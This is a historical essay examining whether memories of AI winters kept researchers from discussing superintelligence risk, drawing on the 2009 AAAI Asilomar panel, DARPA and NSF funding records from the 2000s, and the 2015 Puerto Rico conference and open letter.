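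Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then AAAI's president, commissioned the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. He told The New York Times for *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that AI researchers would eventually have to make some sort of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people very concerned about intelligent machines. He also said that technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that in some ways resembled the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven.

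Horvitz, the president of the field's main society, decided that AI researchers had to respond because people outside the field were already talking about superintelligence. The same talk could have given researchers a reason to keep their distance from the subject.

In its published charge, AAAI asked the panel to consider the prospect of machines reaching human-level abilities or surpassing human intelligence, and to review and respond to concerns about loss of human control. The charge cited Good's intelligence explosion and the writings of Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a singularity. Legg called superintelligent machines "almost taboo" among researchers in the same year, but AAAI, the field's main American society, raised the subject in an official document.

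### Who took part

AAAI listed 25 panel members, including the two chairs. They included Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Barbara Grosz of Harvard, the AI historian Margaret Boden, and Andrew Ng, who later publicly dismissed the risk. David Waltz, who had published a forecast of human-level AI in 1988, was also a member.

The *New Scientist* article *Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009) described the panel as including ethical and legal scholars, but nearly everyone on the list of members was a computer scientist. Wallach and Allen (2009) specialized in machine ethics, the study of how to make automated systems follow moral rules. They remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody from their community had been at the panel's meeting. The panel was a good sample of senior mainstream opinion, but it did not include Omohundro, Legg, Goertzel or Yudkowsky,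 who had recently done the most to develop the argument that superintelligence could be dangerous.

The members began talking by phone and email in mid-2008, in three subgroups. David McAllester, who headed the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, led the subgroup on the pace of progress, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California led the one on potentially disruptive advances, and Waltz led the one on ethical and legal questions.

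They then met in private at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. AAAI gives the date as 21–22 February 2009, a weekend, and Campbell also says they met over a weekend. The *New York Times* date of 25 February, a Wednesday, is therefore probably wrong. AAAI's photograph shows 19 people, which suggests several of the listed members did not attend.

The chairs chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. But they thought AI was in a different position. The biologists had recently halted some of their own experiments and urgently needed rules, whereas AI was making what the chairs called "relatively graceful, ongoing progress".

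### What the panel concluded

Six members joined the chairs to present highlights at the field's main international conference, in Pasadena. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists the hour-long session for the afternoon of 15 July. In a short summary published the next month, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), explained that the final report had not yet appeared.

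The final report seems never to have appeared. When Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted the summary in an academic volume about the singularity, they kept the sentence saying that the final report was still to come. A 2026 copy of AAAI's page on the panel offers only the chairs' report and the conference slides. The interim report, in which two people summarised what 25 had discussed, is therefore the only official account of the panel's reasoning.

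Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The word "overall" allows for some dissent, but they did not say who disagreed or how many did. McAllester's subgroup also complained that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists focused on radical long-term outcomes and overlooked the many opportunities and problems of ordinary applications.

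Panel members had "a shared sense" that more research would be valuable on ways to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computational systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also recommended work to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds of accelerating machine intelligence. Horvitz and Selman wrote that such technical work would probably clarify how likely these events were and what risks each would bring.

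The second recommendation, to study the intelligence explosion, had less support but matters more for the deterrence claim. A researcher could support software verification without taking superintelligence risk seriously, because verification is useful whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. A study of the intelligence explosion has no such separate use. Some of the most respected people in AI proposed it in a document that carried their society's name, and the chairs did not treat the suggestion as embarrassing. However, they did not give it a budget or name anyone to do the work.

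The rest of the report covers nearer-term problems. One subgroup recommended research on privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, and software that criminals or hostile governments might use to learn about people and then secretly act against them. Another considered who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm, and what might happen when machines appear to have feelings. Mitchell, a member of the panel, told *The New York Times* that he had gone in very optimistic about AI and thinking that Kurzweil was far off in his predictions. The meeting made him want to be "more outspoken", particularly about the collection of personal data.

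### What the members told their colleagues

According to Campbell's article, the members told the Pasadena conference that they unanimously agreed human-level AI was possible in principle. They disagreed about when it would arrive, with estimates from 20 to 1000 years. Horvitz and Selman left both findings out of their summary. The range reflected wide disagreement within the panel, whereas McCarthy's "five to 500 years" had expressed only his own uncertainty.

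The members gave these views at a public session of a major conference, and a popular magazine published them twelve days later. This counts against any suspicion that the chairs were more cautious in print than among colleagues. The second step of the deterrence claim, that wariness stopped researchers from discussing human-level AI, therefore does not hold for this group in 2009.

Campbell also reported a reason for the panel's scepticism that does not appear in the chairs' summary. Most members accepted that a runaway chain of self-improving machines was theoretically possible, but they doubted it would happen in the foreseeable future because no existing project looked likely to produce a system that could improve itself. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University said that much AI research was not aimed at general intelligence and produced "idiot-savants" instead. He added that perhaps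 the singularity was "not the biggest of our worries".

This disbelief is sincere and has a technical basis, but it is a stronger argument about the next decade or two than about the longer term. If some members thought human-level AI might be only 20 years away, the lack of a suitable project in 2009 was little reassurance to anyone who agreed with them. The panel's summary does not directly answer Legg's argument for starting early, although the panel partly accepted that argument by recommending the study of verification.

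Dietterich's point may also support Nilsson's complaint about respectability. If Nilsson was right, fear in the 1990s helped produce the shortage of general projects that the panel sincerely cited in 2009 as a reason not to worry. But Nilsson also gave other causes for the retreat to narrow programs, and nothing the members said helps to separate their effects from that of fear.

### Disappointment without winters

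Horvitz and Selman referred to past disappointment only once in the interim report, writing that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress "somewhat disappointing", given people's hopes and expectations over the years. They did not mention AI winters, the Lighthill report, expert systems or lost grants. Nor did they suggest that discussing superintelligence could put anyone's funding at risk.

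In a commentary printed with the 2012 version, the AI researcher Itamar Arel drew a stronger connection. He began with the optimism and "naiveness" of the field's early decades and said the report reflected "disappointment and frustration" at the lack of a breakthrough. Without one, he thought, researchers were bound to interpret AI narrowly. He warned that dismissing scenarios of human-level AI could be a historic mistake. Arel believed that past failures had shaped the panel's outlook by affecting what researchers expected, but he did not suggest that the members were afraid to say what they thought.

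The official report does not mention AI winters, but this is only modest evidence that they did not matter, because few committees would admit to softening their conclusions to protect their members' grants. However, Selman's later slides about the panel and a memo Horvitz wrote in 2014 do not mention winters either, and both men had less reason to hold back by then.

The report's tone is also hard to reconcile with a fear of overpromising. Horvitz and Selman wrote that the panelists shared "a deep enthusiasm and optimism" about AI. They expected great benefits in healthcare, transportation, education, commerce and scientific discovery, and said that AI researchers would clearly lead numerous innovations over the next several decades. People who had learned from the 1980s never to make large promises would be unlikely to write this. They may have learned only to avoid talking about minds,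 while still feeling safe promising better medicine, but the members had just told a conference audience that human-level AI was possible.

### The advice on public communication

McAllester's subgroup suggested that researchers tell people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and share the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort". It also wanted them to teach outsiders about AI's promise and turn attention back to problems people could act on soon.

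This advice shows some concern for AI's public image, which other remarks from the period help explain. Paul Berg, the Nobel laureate who organised the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, told *The New York Times* that scientists should engage the public before alarm and opposition hardened. He gave genetically modified foods as an example of waiting too long. Five years later, Horvitz (2014) asked in *Reflections and Framing* how anxiety about loss of control, which some people considered premature or mistaken, might lead to "a slow down or shutdown of important AI research". He thought researchers needed to address such anxieties "even if they are unwarranted".

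Horvitz worried about losing research, so his concern could act as a deterrent. But the mechanism is almost the opposite of an AI winter. In a winter, funders withdraw because machines have done too little, whereas Horvitz worried that the public would turn against AI for fear that machines would do too much. Researchers could learn to fear such a backlash from the dispute over genetically modified crops, without knowing anything about Lighthill or the expert-system companies.

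Sincere sceptics would also give this advice. A scientist who thinks people are frightened of something very unlikely has good reason to tell them so, whatever the effect on the field's reputation.

The order in which the panel wanted things done is harder to defend. Some members thought that nobody had yet defined an intelligence explosion well enough to judge how likely it was, but the subgroup already wanted to assure the public that it was unlikely. It also wanted scientists to share a rationale that the chairs did not set out in their summary. A group mainly trying to find out the answer might have waited longer to announce one, though one can reasonably doubt a vague prediction before anyone makes it precise. Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, objected to the advice soon afterwards, grouping it with reassurances from Kurzweil and the technologist Jaron Lanier.

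The press coverage gave researchers another reason for caution. *The New York Times* accurately reported that the members "generally discounted" the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences, but said in its headline that scientists were worried. It opened the article with researchers debating whether to limit work that might lead to loss of human control. Gizmodo went further in *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms In Wake of Invite-Only Asilomar Conference*, reporting that a growing number of scientists said people should be quaking over dangerous AI.

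A panel that had met partly to respond to public anxiety had led to alarming headlines, even though most of its members were sceptics. The chairs published their advice on outreach shortly after this coverage and may have written some of it in response. Researchers who followed the episode could have concluded that even careful public discussion of superintelligence risk would make their field look dangerous or silly. Researchers could have drawn a similar lesson in 1970 from the doubtful *Life* interview with Minsky.

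### Later recollections

Selman described the panel's mood about five years later in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk. He wrote that the general sentiment was that developments in AI required careful study but that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". He added that warnings about risk had come from outside AI and that members had felt they were "too alarmist and perhaps 'over-hyped'".

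Anyone who claims that AI winters deterred this work has to explain why researchers punished for making promises would also avoid giving warnings. The word "over-hyped" is useful evidence here, because Selman's recollection suggests that at least some members heard the warnings as another kind of hype. Researchers whose field had often suffered from exaggeration might have been quick to recognise it, or might have seen it where there was none. But the members could have formed the same opinion simply by reading Kurzweil. Selman also linked the feeling to the warnings coming from outside the field, and experts in most fields tend to discount outsiders.

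By the time of the talk, Selman thought that AI systems needed safeguards, and he described the panel as having found the matter less urgent than he now did. He did not say that anyone on the panel had been privately worried, though he could have gained some credit by claiming that he or others had seen the danger early and kept quiet. He said many researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work.

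Horvitz's public remarks were less consistent. In 2009 he compared the technologists' ideas to the Rapture. In a later radio interview he doubted that a virtual receptionist like the one he was building could ever lead to something that took over the world. In the presenter's paraphrase, that would be like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. Asked whether he therefore found the singularity ridiculous, he answered "Well, no", and said that there had been a mix of views and that he had mixed feelings himself.

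Horvitz also later summarised the panel differently. His slides for a presentation, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), listed "differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence" among the panel's findings, whereas he and Selman had originally reported overall scepticism. Both descriptions can be true, since most members may have been sceptical while a few were not. But he gave the disagreement more prominence after the subject had become more respectable, and a historian should prefer the 2009 wording. Another item on the 2016 slide, the relevance of containment, is less likely to be hindsight, because *The New York Times* had already mentioned in 2009 that researchers might do some work in a high-security laboratory.

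The panel does not seem to have harmed Horvitz's standing. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, recall that it drew "many positive responses", which encouraged him to set up a hundred-year programme of studies at Stanford University in 2014. In his memo for the programme, Horvitz lists loss of control among 18 topics and asks what research would help people understand a dangerous superintelligence. He was a past president of AAAI with a job at Microsoft, so his experience is weak evidence of what a junior academic could expect.

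Grosz and Peter Stone both served on the 2009 panel and went on to lead the Stanford programme's first committee and its first study, which focused on specialised applications. In their 2018 article they wrote that a general-purpose AI capability "remains science fiction". Funders and famous scientists had taken up superintelligence risk by then, so the two had much less to lose by expressing concern. If fear had restrained them in 2009, their statements should have changed more by 2018. Their consistency suggests they meant what the panel said.

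### McAllester's dissent

The closest example of a private opinion that contradicted the report comes from McAllester, who had chaired the subgroup on control. A correspondent later emailed him to ask whether there had been any progress in sharing the reasons for scientists' comfort. He replied that "many people" had supported the report's wording, but that he himself thought an AI chain reaction within a few decades "should not be dismissed". By a chain reaction he meant a computer repeatedly improving itself. Readers of the interim report would not have known that he disagreed with the subgroup's most quotable conclusion.

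But McAllester had shared his opinion with the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who described their conversation on a widely read blog on 31 July 2009, before the chairs published their report. According to Fortnow's post, *The Singularity* (2009), McAllester would not commit to a date but said that the singularity could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. Fortnow named McAllester in the post. Fortnow disagreed with him because he believed that people think in ways computers never can.

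McAllester's dissent was also not a warning about catastrophe. In the same email he said of the chain reaction, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen." He later wrote that it seemed prudent to consider how to make advanced AI friendly, but he expected the early stages of general intelligence to be safe. He differed from his colleagues mainly over how soon such machines might come. If pressure had kept him silent in 2009, the public would have lost an optimistic forecast.

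One dissenter cannot show that others were suppressing their fears. His email shows that a committee's summary can hide disagreement, and other members may have had doubts that they never mentioned to a blogger or a correspondent. But his remark that many people supported the wording implies that the majority agreed with it. To show that fear shaped the report, we would need a member's letter or a draft in which someone removed a concern because of how funders or colleagues would react. The panel's members were also unlikely to be frightened, because McAllester ran an institute and AAAI had chosen the others for being already well known for their contributions to AI.

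## What research funders paid for in the 2000s

Some members of the AAAI panel wanted research on the intelligence explosion, but the panel had no money to fund it. An American academic seeking money for this work would normally have applied to DARPA or to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's basic research outside medicine. If these agencies rejected any proposal that sounded like human-level AI, researchers had a practical reason to avoid the subject, whatever they thought of it. The agencies' budgets and award notices show which research goals they were willing to fund.

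### AI under other names

The expert-system bust made AI grants scarcer, which reduced the opportunities for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers (Haigh 2024). In *Between the Booms*, a column about AI from the late 1980s to 2012, Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that large numbers of established AI professors left for other areas. But combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986 and kept falling until about 1999. Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, likewise treats the bust as a commercial failure that also affected research funding.

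The shortage therefore hurt people at the start of their careers most, and they also had the most reason to worry about what hiring committees thought. Someone who struggled to find a postdoctoral post in 1995 could have been a professor by 2005, applying for grants and judging other people's applications. The memory of the winter could plausibly have lasted into the 2000s this way, but this is a guess, because Haigh does not follow individual careers.

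Haigh gives no totals for grants, but the National Research Council reports some for DARPA. By the mid-1990s, the agency had spread its AI money across several programs, each with its own military application. Its information sciences budget, which included basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, while an applied program on intelligent systems and software received about $60 million in 1995. Researchers could still apply for money for practical work, but they had less to compete for if they wanted to study intelligence for its own sake.

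Much AI work continued under other names. Companies that had sold expert systems in the 1980s sold much the same idea in the 1990s as "business logic". IBM's speech-recognition group did not think of its work as AI, although ARPA had classed its own 1970s speech program as AI. According to Haigh, people were until recently more likely to promote neural networks as machine learning, deep learning or big data than as artificial intelligence.

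Haigh blames this partly on the stigma the winter had attached to the name "artificial intelligence". But the field's old focus on symbols and rules also made specialists in neural networks feel more at home elsewhere. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists to join its program committee and found that few were interested. They were building careers in another community, with its own conferences, and depended little on AI's reputation.

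Stigma attached to the name "artificial intelligence" was much narrower than fear of the subject. A researcher who called a neural network "machine learning" in a grant application was avoiding an association with failed companies, and might never have thought about superintelligence. The stigma also varied. IBM began work around 2005 on Watson, a question-answering system, and presented it to the public as artificial intelligence when it beat human champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

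Haigh quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote in 1991 that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more" and complained of a retreat into specialized subproblems. Brooks exaggerated, since David Waltz had published his forecast three years earlier, but he was describing his own field soon after the bust, and Nilsson would say much the same in 1995. Brooks's reasons were technical, though. He thought traditional AI had stalled, and he proposed building robots that behaved like insects, whose small brains still let them move fluidly and carry out complex tasks.

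### DARPA's cognitive systems

DARPA returned to large ambitions in 2002. Brachman and Lemnios (2002), the director and deputy director of its Information Processing Technology Office, announced the change in *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision*, published in a newsletter for computing researchers. Their office was the successor to the one that had paid for much of the early work on AI. They wanted computers that could reason, learn from experience, explain themselves and cope with surprises. Their ultimate goal was "to create systems that know what they're doing".

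Brachman and Lemnios admitted that many of their goals were familiar and asked why anyone should expect to do better this time. They gave three reasons: computers would soon match the processing power of animal brains and perhaps human ones, neuroscience had produced new models of how the brain works, and AI programs were already succeeding in uses such as controlling spacecraft and recognizing speech. They conceded that none of these was decisive by itself. If the two officials remembered the AI winter, the memory seems to have made them feel they owed readers an argument, but it did not stop them from proposing the work or asking for "a few passionate visionaries" to come and run it.

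The largest project to follow was the Personalized Assistant that Learns, or PAL, which aimed to build a software assistant for military commanders and their staff. DARPA announced the first contracts in July 2003 (DARPA 2003). SRI, Nilsson's former employer, received $22 million for the first phase of a five-year project called CALO, short for Cognitive Agent that Learns and Observes. It shared the money with 20 subcontractors, including MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Yale. Carnegie Mellon received $7 million for RADAR, a system to help busy managers with email, meetings, office space and quarterly reports. In its history of CALO, SRI says the whole PAL program cost $150 million over five years and involved more than 300 researchers.

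DARPA's web page *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)* described the program as the first broad research program in cognitive systems since the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose collapse McDermott had feared in 1984. DARPA would probably not have chosen that comparison if it had been ashamed of the 1980s. Its officials cited the initiative as a precedent and said that better hardware and methods had changed the prospects.

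DARPA's annual budget requests to Congress show how much it wanted to spend. Its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2006) describes the purpose of Cognitive Computing Systems, a budget line that paid for PAL and related projects. DARPA promised machines with "facilities for self-awareness" and far more autonomy than existing systems. The table compares the agency's plan of February 2005 with the amounts it reported in requests dated 2006, 2008, 2010 and 2011.

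| Fiscal year | Planned in February 2005 ($ million) | Reported later ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 149.8 | 145.8 |
| 2006 | 200.8 | 163.4 |
| 2007 | 241.0 | 165.4 |
| 2008 | 263.4 | 174.7 |
| 2009 | 274.2 | 122.8 |
| 2010 | 301.2 | 132.6 |
| 2011 | 309.2 | 90.1 |

The figures for 2006, 2008 and 2011 date from partway through those years, so the final amounts may differ. Even so, DARPA was spending well over $100 million a year on these projects throughout the second half of the decade. Its entire AI budget in 1988 was $187 million, according to figures collected by the National Research Council. A dollar was worth much less by 2008, and the two totals do not cover the same kinds of work, but the comparison still shows that DARPA was again paying for ambitious machine intelligence on a large scale.

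Congress cut $35 million from the cognitive computing project for 2006, and DARPA reduced its plans for the following year in response. The agency didn't record Congress's reasons, so the cut isn't evidence that Congress was punishing hype. At least part of the fall in 2009 was due to progress. DARPA reported that some of PAL's technology was mature enough to move to a different part of the budget, where it would be adapted for command-and-control systems.

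DARPA's language became more modest over the same years. In 2006 it opened its description of the program by promising that the results would "literally be systems that know what they are doing". By February 2008 it had removed that promise and the reference to self-awareness from the opening, and wrote instead about reasoning, learning and autonomy. Officials may have toned down the text because Congress had cut their funding, or because the projects were closer to delivery. A researcher who read both versions could have taken the change as a hint, but DARPA still planned to develop a way for an assistant like PAL to examine its own behaviour and learn from it.

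Other projects were at least as ambitious. DARPA budgeted $6.7 million in 2008 for Bootstrapped Learning, which aimed to teach computers complex ideas from a curriculum, one level at a time, as people learn them. Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (2007) described another program that used findings from psychology and brain science to build software much closer to human abilities than earlier AI. According to the article, DARPA might turn the work into one of its Grand Challenges, public contests in which teams try to solve a hard technical problem.

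This counts against the idea that the winters left funders with a blanket aversion to large goals in AI and, somewhat less strongly, against the idea that researchers had such an aversion. Hundreds of researchers, including some from the elite laboratories that had suffered most from DARPA's earlier policy changes, joined a program whose managers talked openly about machines that understood themselves. They could have joined for the money while privately thinking the rhetoric was nonsense, since the daily work was often as mundane as sorting email. But in that case, they were not very worried that the rhetoric would damage their reputations.

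PAL's goal was an assistant that could learn a commander's habits and prepare a briefing, not human-level AI. DARPA justified the cost by pointing to smaller command staffs and cheaper software. This fits Nilsson's experience in the 1990s, when he could propose something close to general intelligence as long as he presented it as a practical test. The program had no obvious place for a proposal to study what would happen if such systems became far more intelligent than their users.

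The program's founders did discuss people becoming unable to manage complex machines, but they saw this as a reason to build more capable ones. Brachman and Lemnios wrote that many existing computer systems had become "virtually impossible for humans to understand, use, or maintain". Michie had proposed audits in response to a similar worry in 1973, but Brachman and Lemnios wanted computers that would take more responsibility for their own behaviour and maintenance. They were probably sincere, although officials trying to launch an expensive program have little reason to dwell on its possible dangers.

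DARPA paid for some work on keeping PAL's assistants under their users' control. One of the program's tasks for 2008 was to find a way to translate a user's guidance into a precise machine language, so that developers could verify that the system was doing what the user intended. People worried about superintelligence would recognize the problem, because Omohundro's argument that year was about machines that pursue goals their builders did not mean to give them. PAL's developers had a more immediate reason to solve it, since an assistant that misunderstood an officer's instructions would be of little use.

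### Grants for machine ethics

A few public funders paid for research on how machines ought to behave. In January 2005 the National Science Foundation (2005) began a two-year grant of $110,631 to the University of Hartford for a project called *Towards Machine Ethics*. The investigators, Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson and Chris Armen, planned two prototype programs. One would take ethical considerations into account in a limited area of work. The other would learn how to weigh conflicting duties so that it could decide what to do.

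In their abstract, the applicants warned that it was dangerous to let intelligent machines act on the world without restraints. They said people had worried about this since the beginning of the twentieth century, but scientists had done little serious work on it. They considered the work timely because newer machines would have less supervision, whereas earlier ones either could do little harm, like a calculator, or had a human operator, like a robot on a car assembly line. An applicant could therefore describe the control of intelligent machines as a neglected problem and still get NSF funding.

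The grant was small, though, and came from the NSF's Small Grants for Exploratory Research, which were meant for untested ideas and which staff could approve without outside review. The award shows that one program officer was open to the subject, but it is much weaker evidence of what the AI researchers who would have reviewed an ordinary proposal thought. The same officer, Ephraim Glinert, also handled a later award, in which the National Science Foundation (2011) gave Hartford $76,243 for further work on ethical principles for autonomous systems.

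The American military had a more pressing interest in the subject because it expected to use armed robots. The Defense Department gave Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, $290,000 over three years, according to Georgia Tech's *Robot Ethics Proposal Funded By DoD* (2006). Arkin proposed to give robots "an artificial conscience" by restricting their actions to what the Geneva Conventions and the rules of engagement allow, and he hoped that robots built this way might behave more humanely than soldiers under extreme stress. The Office of Naval Research also published *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report by Lin, Bekey and others on the risks and ethics of such machines.

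The European Commission paid for ETHICBOTS through a program on science and society. The project ran from November 2005 to April 2008, according to Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Emerging Technoethics of Human Interaction with Communication, Bionic and Robotic Systems*. A team in Naples coordinated it. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a group of AI researchers, roboticists, philosophers, psychologists and anthropologists who were to identify ethical problems in three areas: people using software agents, people sharing spaces with autonomous robots, and people with machine parts implanted in their bodies.

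These projects show that funders would pay for some work on controlling machines. But the machines already existed or seemed likely to exist soon, and the investigators could say who would use the results. The sums were also small. The first Hartford grant and Arkin's award together came to about $400,000, roughly 1% of the $39 million that DARPA reported for PAL in 2007 alone. Machine ethics would have given funders a safe way to support research on dangerous machines if they had been looking for one, but they funded little of it.

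The investigators on the Hartford grant promised to organize an AAAI symposium on machine ethics, tentatively in the autumn of 2005. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* to that symposium. Hibbard (2005) argued that such machines threatened to end the rough equality of intelligence on which social equality partly depends, and he wanted a broad political movement to regulate their motives. Most of the papers AAAI (2005) lists for the meeting are about nearer problems, such as a household robot that follows utilitarian ethics and whether Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics make sense.

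Hibbard submitted his paper to a conference, not to a funder, so it does not show whether an agency would have supported him. He did put his university's name on it, four years before there was an AAAI panel for him to respond to. A small public grant for near-term research had also helped create a meeting where he thought the paper might be welcome.

Researchers could also apply to the National Science Foundation for money for less technical work. Its call for proposals *Science and Society (S&S)*, with a first deadline in August 2005, had a component for ethics and values in science, engineering and technology. A philosopher who wanted to study superintelligence risk therefore had a suitable program to apply to, and would not have had to impress a panel of AI researchers. The reviewers might still have thought the topic absurd.

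The National Science Foundation's ordinary AI grants were a much larger pool. For 2007 the foundation expected to make about 150 awards, worth $50 million in total, through its main call for research on information and intelligent systems. For 2008 it raised the figures to about 155 awards and $55 million. AI was only part of this, since the calls also covered databases and the way people use computers. The average award was around $350,000, enough for a professor to pay a student or two for several years. Theoretical work on superintelligence would have fitted easily within that amount, so cost probably didn't keep people from applying.

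### Money from outside the agencies

Some of the people most interested in superintelligence risk did not need money from the agencies. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, belonged to a school endowed by the technology writer James Martin. The Singularity Institute relied on donations. Both could pay people to study superintelligence without having to convince a panel of computer scientists that the subject was respectable.

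Private support makes funding harder to use as evidence of deterrence. A few donors were willing to pay, but donors choose causes they already believe in, so their support is weak evidence of what a government agency would have done. Private money also gave the most committed researchers less reason to apply for public grants. If Bostrom's colleagues had their salaries covered and never asked a research council for money to study superintelligence, they would have lacked a public grant because of their private funding rather than fear.

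At least one public funder supported work of this kind without apparent difficulty. The Swiss National Science Foundation's grants for Legg's doctorate paid for a thesis that was mostly mathematics but ended with a discussion of risk. A researcher could thus write about risk with public funding by attaching it to other work. Legg does not seem to have been disguising the subject, since he put superintelligence in his title.

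### What missing grants can show

None of the public awards and budgets described so far was mainly for studying how people might lose control of a superintelligence. There may have been others that were, so these few projects do not show that funders avoided the subject or that researchers knew they did. To show that the NSF made no such grant between 2000 and 2009, someone would have to search the titles and abstracts of its awards for "superintelligence", "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "friendly AI", and then for vaguer terms such as "machine ethics", "autonomous agents" and "verification". The vaguer terms would return many unrelated awards, so a person would have to read the results.

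Even a careful search that found nothing would leave the main question open. Perhaps nobody applied, either because researchers feared the reaction or because they thought the danger remote, did not know how to study it, or already had private money. Perhaps people did apply and reviewers turned them down, either out of prejudice against the topic or because they honestly judged the proposals weak. Agencies rarely publish rejected proposals. An agency may also have paid for relevant work under another name, as the Swiss foundation did with Legg's, and the search would have missed it.

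An invented example shows how little a lack of grants can settle. Suppose we start out thinking that a strong deterrent and sincere disbelief are equally likely explanations of the silence. Suppose that if there was a strong deterrent, the chance of finding no grants at all for superintelligence risk would be 95%, because hardly anyone would dare to apply. If researchers sincerely disbelieved in the danger, the chance would be 90%, because hardly anyone would want to. After learning that there were no grants, we should put the probability of deterrence at

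0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

Our estimate would have risen from 50% to about 51%. The numbers are made up, but any plausible numbers would give a similar result as long as both explanations lead us to expect few or no grants.

Withdrawn proposals would be much more informative. Imagine that historians found documents in which researchers had drafted applications on superintelligence risk and then withdrawn them because they feared the reaction. Suppose the chance of finding such documents is 30% if there was a strong deterrent, since most frightened researchers would never write a draft, and 5% if there was only sincere disbelief. Finding them would raise the probability of deterrence from 50% to

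0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 0.86.

The discovery would matter because it is six times as likely under one explanation as under the other, even though it is fairly unlikely under both.

With the same invented numbers, if historians looked everywhere and found no withdrawn proposals, the probability of deterrence would fall to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95), or about 42%. That would weaken the claim modestly. If they looked in only a few places and had a one in ten chance of finding any documents that existed, the probability would fall only to about 49%.

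The documents that DARPA, the NSF and the other funders published contain no record of a withdrawn or disguised proposal of this kind, but they are the wrong place to look because they list what the agencies paid for. In their accounts of the decade, Legg and Goertzel describe ridicule and private interest, and Selman describes scepticism, but none of this shows that anybody was afraid to submit an application. Stronger evidence, if it exists, is more likely to be in researchers' own files or in their correspondence with program officers, who often tell applicants informally whether an idea is worth submitting.

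## The 2015 safety grants and the return of open discussion

In January 2015, dozens of leading AI researchers signed a public call for research on making AI systems do what people want. By July, a private institute had chosen 37 projects to fund, including several on superintelligence. The reasons researchers began discussing superintelligence risk openly again may help explain their earlier silence.

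If researchers had kept quiet to protect their reputations, those already worried about superintelligence should have spoken up once respected colleagues and sponsors backed the subject. If they had lacked money, they should have applied as soon as grants became available. If they had sincerely disbelieved in the danger, technical progress should have changed their minds before they changed their public statements. Because new money also attracts newcomers, the most informative evidence comes from comparing individual applicants' proposals with their earlier views.

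### How the subject reopened

Technical progress preceded the return of open discussion. In 2012 a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, the company Legg had co-founded. It was Google's largest European acquisition at the time, according to the participant biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). A group that openly wanted to build general intelligence now belonged to one of the world's richest companies. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out later that year.

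The most prominent academic to take up the subject was Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. Time reports that around 2013 he became preoccupied with what would happen if AI succeeded. In 2014 he, Stephen Hawking and two other physicists published a newspaper article warning about superintelligent machines. In 2015 he gave a public lecture in Cambridge. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) reproduces the lecture announcement, in which he acknowledged that some mainstream researchers dismissed such concerns but argued that the field needed "a fundamental reorientation".

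Selman had recalled that in 2009 the warnings came from outside AI, which made them easier to discount. Russell was an AI researcher with tenure and an international reputation, so he could speak without much risk to his career, and younger researchers could now cite him.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 and led by the physicist Max Tegmark, then brought the two sides together. It held a private conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015, with 79 participants. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and of the institute, paid for it. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a three-hour session on how and when people might create human-level AI and another called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Selman, Bostrom, Tallinn and the entrepreneur Elon Musk spoke in the second, and Legg and Yudkowsky were on the discussion panel.

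Legg and Yudkowsky, whom AAAI had not included in its 2008–09 study, were now discussing the intelligence explosion with one of the study's chairs. Horvitz, the other chair, helped organise the conference, and at least three more members of the AAAI panel attended: Tom Mitchell, Tom Dietterich and Margaret Boden.

However, the organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's talks or statements without permission, in order to encourage "candid and constructive discussions". This suggests they expected some participants to be less candid in public, although many private meetings have similar rules.

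### A letter that sceptics could sign

The institute published an open letter after the conference. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. By the end of the year it had about 8,600 signatures. The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the presidents of AAAI and of the main international AI conference, and research leaders at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM.

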